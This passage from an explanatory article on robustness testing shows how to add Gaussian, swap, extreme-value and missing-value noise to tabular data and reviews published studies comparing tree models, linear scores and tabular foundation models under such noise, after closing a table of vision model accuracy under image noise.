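| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

The accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 differed by less than 2 points on clean images and by almost 8 points under the strongest noise. Claude's accuracy fell at every step, so chance is an unlikely explanation. None of the ten models lost nearly as much accuracy as some image classifiers have.

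A small drop in accuracy is less evidence of robustness in the weaker models. Jawaid and colleagues calculated the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Judging from their adjusted scores, this baseline is about 37% on average. Inkling was barely above it on clean images, so it had little accuracy to lose. Claude was about 25 points above it, and the noise removed roughly a quarter of that margin.

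These results cover one type of noise on computer-drawn images and leave out the newest closed models. There appears to be no random-noise test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Chen's 2026 comparison of models with people included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol but tested only blur. Anyone who plans to use one of these models on noisy images will have to test it themselves, ideally including a run without images.

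## Adding noise to tables

A table has one case per row, such as a loan applicant, and one property per column, such as age or income. As in noise tests on images, the tester alters the inputs to a trained model and keeps the labels. But columns have different units and meanings, so the pixel formulas don't apply directly. There is also less evidence than for images, partly because many studies of noisy tables alter the training data instead.

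### Noise for columns with different units

A single σ suits a whole image because all pixels share one scale, but the columns of a table can have different scales. Suppose a table gives age in years, with a standard deviation of 15, and income in dollars, with a standard deviation of 30,000. Noise with σ = 10 would have two thirds of the standard deviation of age but only 1/3,000 of that of income. If the table gave the same incomes in thousands of dollars, σ would be a third of their standard deviation.

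The tester should therefore scale the noise by each column's standard deviation *s*<sub>j</sub>, measured on the training rows. For row *i* and column *j*,

$$\tilde{x}_{ij}=x_{ij}+b_{ij}\,k\,s_j\,\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim N(0,1).$$

Here *k* sets the strength, and *b*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the noise affects only a share *p* of the entries. Other kinds of noise imitate other faults:

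| Noise | Effect on an entry | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | shifts by a random amount | imprecise measurement |
| Extreme value | jumps far outside the usual range | wrong unit, misplaced decimal point |
| Swap | takes another row's value from the same column | mixed-up records |
| Missing value | disappears, and software often fills in the column's median | skipped question, failed sensor |
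| Category change | becomes another category or "unknown" | coding mistake |

Swap noise gives a number an expected squared change of 2*s*<sub>j</sub>², twice that of Gaussian noise with *k* = 1. In a column of categories, though, a swap often changes nothing. If 90% of rows share one category and the rest share another, 82% of swaps leave the entry unchanged, so testers should report the share of entries that changed.

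Adding missing values also requires a rule for where they occur. *CURED* (2026), a tool for adding errors to tables, distinguishes errors that are independent of the data, errors that depend on another column, and errors that depend on the affected value itself. An example of the last kind is when people with high incomes tend to leave the income field blank. Filling those gaps with the median makes their incomes systematically too low. *AdapTable* (2024) distinguishes scattered gaps from a column that is missing in every test row.

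Scaling noise by the standard deviation works poorly for very uneven columns. If 99% of customers have no overdue debt and 1% owe $10,000, the standard deviation is about $995. Noise with *k* = 0.5 then gives nearly every customer a debt, or a negative debt, of a few hundred dollars. Swap noise works better for such columns.

### Impossible rows and changed answers

If the ages in a table have a standard deviation of 15 years and *k* = 0.5, the noise has a 25% chance of making a five-year-old's age negative. A model's answer to such a row is poor evidence of how it would behave in use, because the software would probably reject the entry.

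*Stochastic Perturbations of Tabular Features for Non-Deterministic Inference with Automunge* (Teague, 2022) describes a way to keep noisy values within a column's range. The method rescales the column to run from 0 to 1, limits the noise to ±0.5, and shrinks any noise that would move a value towards the nearer end of the range. Low values then move up more than down, so the method also adjusts the average of the noise to compensate. Neither this method nor swap noise can prevent impossible combinations of values, such as a widowed eight-year-old.

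Noise can also change the correct answer. Suppose people qualify for a pension at 65, a model predicts who qualifies, and noise changes an age from 64 to 66. The original label is still correct if the noise represents a typing error, since the person is still 64, but it is wrong if the changed row represents a different person. People who run noise tests normally assume a typing error, and they should state this when they report their results.

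Even then, no model could tell this person from someone who really is 66. With images, testers can check whether people still recognise the object, but few people could classify a row of numbers by looking at it. Testers can instead train a model on equally noisy rows. The best possible accuracy on those rows is at least as high as that model's accuracy.

### A linear score and a decision tree

An invented example shows how the type of noise can change which of two models performs better. A table has nine columns and two equally common classes. In class A all nine values are +1, and in class B all nine are −1, so every column has a standard deviation of 1.

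The linear score adds up the nine values and predicts A if the sum is positive. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to single columns, and here it needs only one test, whether column 1 is above 0. Both models are 100% accurate on clean rows.

Gaussian noise with *k* = 1 shifts every entry at random. Each row's nine shifts partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 3. The clean sum is 9 away from zero, so the linear score fails only when the summed noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens in 0.1% of rows. The tree fails when the noise in column 1 exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens in 15.9% of rows.

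Next, we replace one randomly chosen entry in each clean row with +20 or −20, with equal probability. The other eight values add up to only +8 or −8, so the extreme entry determines the linear model's answer, which is wrong half the time. The size of the extreme entry doesn't affect the tree. The tree is affected only if that entry is in column 1 and on the wrong side of the threshold, which happens in one row in 18.

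| Noise | Linear score | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian, *k* = 1, every entry | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Swap, a quarter of entries | 99.8% | 87.5% |
| One extreme entry per row | 50.0% | 94.4% |

The linear score's accuracy falls to chance under extreme values, although the other eight columns still give the right answer. Limiting every entry to the range seen in training before computing the score would fix this with one line of code. The extreme value would become +1 or −1, and the linear score would be right every time. A noise test should therefore include all the preparation steps that will be used with the model in practice.

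Real models differ less clearly, because a linear score that depends mainly on one column benefits little from averaging, and practical tree models combine many trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees that each learn from a random sample of the rows. Software libraries such as XGBoost and CatBoost build boosted trees, adding each tree to correct the errors of those before it.

### Real models with noisy test rows

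In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) trained eight models on clean rows and tested them all on the same altered rows. They used three datasets, on heart disease, income and bank marketing, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. At the stronger setting, the noise affected half of the numerical entries, with *k* = 0.5. In a separate test, half of all entries were missing.

Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the three datasets for five of the models. The clean averages were calculated from the published scores.

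| Model | Clean AUROC | Loss, noise | Loss, missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.874 | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| Random forest | 0.873 | 0.055 | 0.109 |
| FlagGAM | 0.864 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Logistic regression (a linear score) | 0.851 | 0.041 | 0.093 |

The random forest and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up one learned curve per column, performed almost equally well on clean rows. The random forest's performance dropped about twice as much under both alterations. Its trees had no depth limit, so there may have been more thresholds for noise to push a value across, but the study didn't test this.

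The score of FlagGAM, the researchers' own method, fell the least. FlagGAM turns each numerical column into at most two threshold rules, so a small change in a value matters only if it crosses a threshold. But XGBoost started higher and stayed ahead, scoring about 0.850 to FlagGAM's 0.841 under noise and 0.830 to 0.825 with missing values.

No model's accuracy collapsed, but the noise was mild. The signal-to-noise ratio in the numerical columns was about 9 decibels, close to that of a typical photograph with ImageNet-C's weakest Gaussian noise. Zhao and Welsch did not test extreme values, so their results can't show whether the reversal in the invented example occurs in practice.

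### Noise in training rows, test rows or both

Teague compared adding noise to the training rows, the test rows and both, using a public dataset for detecting payment fraud. The models were a four-layer neural network, CatBoost and XGBoost, all with default settings.

Gaussian noise in the numerical training columns improved the neural network and made it robust to matching noise in the test rows. Noise in the test rows alone made the network worse. Training noise lowered XGBoost's performance whether or not the test rows were noisy. A likely reason is that noise blurs the places where a tree should put its thresholds. Mild noise in the test rows alone did XGBoost little harm. CatBoost tolerated training noise better than XGBoost did.

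The type of noise mattered too. Swap noise in numerical columns steadily lowered the neural network's performance even when the training rows contained it. The models tolerated much stronger Gaussian noise when it affected only a small share of entries. By default, Teague's software adds noise with *k* = 0.06 to numerical test entries and changes 1% of categories, and these defaults seemed cautious in the experiments. The study covers one dataset and presents its scores only as charts, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

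Errors in training rows often matter little if the test rows are clean. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, trained 21,840 models on data about online shoppers, with errors in up to 80% of the affected training entries. Only 44 of 728 combinations of model, error type and affected columns changed the score by more than 5% on average. Of these, 34 involved a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. A model can learn to rely less on a column that is unreliable in training, but it can't do this if the column only becomes unreliable in use, so these results are weak evidence of how noisy test rows affect accuracy.

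### Useless extra columns

Some studies call a table noisy when it has extra columns of random numbers unrelated to the answer. The original entries stay the same, and the model trains with the extra columns present. This tests whether the model can learn to ignore useless information.

In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) added useless columns to 12 datasets. They compared XGBoost with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain neural network, and the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables. They tuned each model and averaged the results over ten random starts. On average, the useless columns harmed the MLP more than they harmed XGBoost or the FT-Transformer, which were about equally robust.

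On a dataset of eye movements, the MLP's published accuracy fell from 53.8% with half of the columns random to 50.2% with three quarters random. On a dataset of gestures, it fell from 46.6% to 41.7%. With half of the columns random, using XGBoost to select columns beforehand raised the MLP's accuracy to 59.0% on eye movements and 50.2% on gestures.

A decision tree splits on one column at a time and can leave out useless ones, whereas the first layer of an MLP mixes all the columns. This doesn't help the tree when a column it splits on becomes noisy.

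### Wrong training labels

In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested a tabular foundation model on data with label noise, which leaves every feature column intact. Such a model is trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often computer-generated. It then receives a new table's labelled training rows and unlabelled test rows, and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

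The researchers chose six two-class datasets with little natural noise and replaced between 0% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. Across five runs with different splits, the performance of the foundation models TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 tended to drop less than that of tree-based models such as CatBoost. The results appear only as curves.

The highest setting randomises 50% of the training labels. If both classes are equally likely, half of the random labels are right by chance, so only about a quarter of all training labels are wrong. Another study used harsher noise, flipping 35% of the labels.

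### What is known about tabular foundation models

In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) found that the foundation model TabPFN kept a high, stable AUROC with 35% of labels flipped and, separately, with up to 510 random columns added to two useful ones. The tests cover less than the title implies. They used artificial data, included no other model for comparison, and left predictions on altered versions of a dataset to future work.

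Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced the second version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They added shuffled, useless columns to tables and created outliers by giving each cell a 2% chance of being multiplied by some factor. TabPFN was no more vulnerable to this noise than the models they compared it with. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), padding the tables with noise lowered the accuracy of three foundation models by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

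Direct tests of noisy entries are small or incomplete. *GOTabPFN* (2026) reports that strong additive noise lowered the accuracy of a TabPFN variant from 98.39% to 95.16%. The dataset has only 62 samples, so the drop is two more misclassified samples. When every input was zero, the model scored 64.52%, which is the larger class's share of the samples.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) compared two versions of one foundation model. On a dataset of vehicles, noise in the columns cut the gap between them from 31.2 to 15.3 points. The paper gives only the differences, so it's unclear how much accuracy either version lost. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) altered test rows, but with changes chosen to fool the models.

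Published ratings can hide this lack of evidence. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) raised TabPFN-2.5's score for "data noise robustness" from 9 to 10 after the model did well on a general benchmark. The paper notes that this benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

No published test appears to give several foundation models and boosted trees the same clean training rows, then compare their accuracy on test rows corrupted at several strengths by Gaussian noise, extreme values, swaps, missing entries and changed categories. So we don't yet know whether foundation models that are equally accurate on clean tables differ as much under noise as image classifiers do.

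Zhao and Welsch's design would be a good starting point. A foundation model receives training and test rows together, so the tester must alter only the test rows. The report should also describe how the software handles missing values and outliers. TabICLv2, for instance, replaces missing values with an average, so a test with missing values partly measures how well that replacement works.
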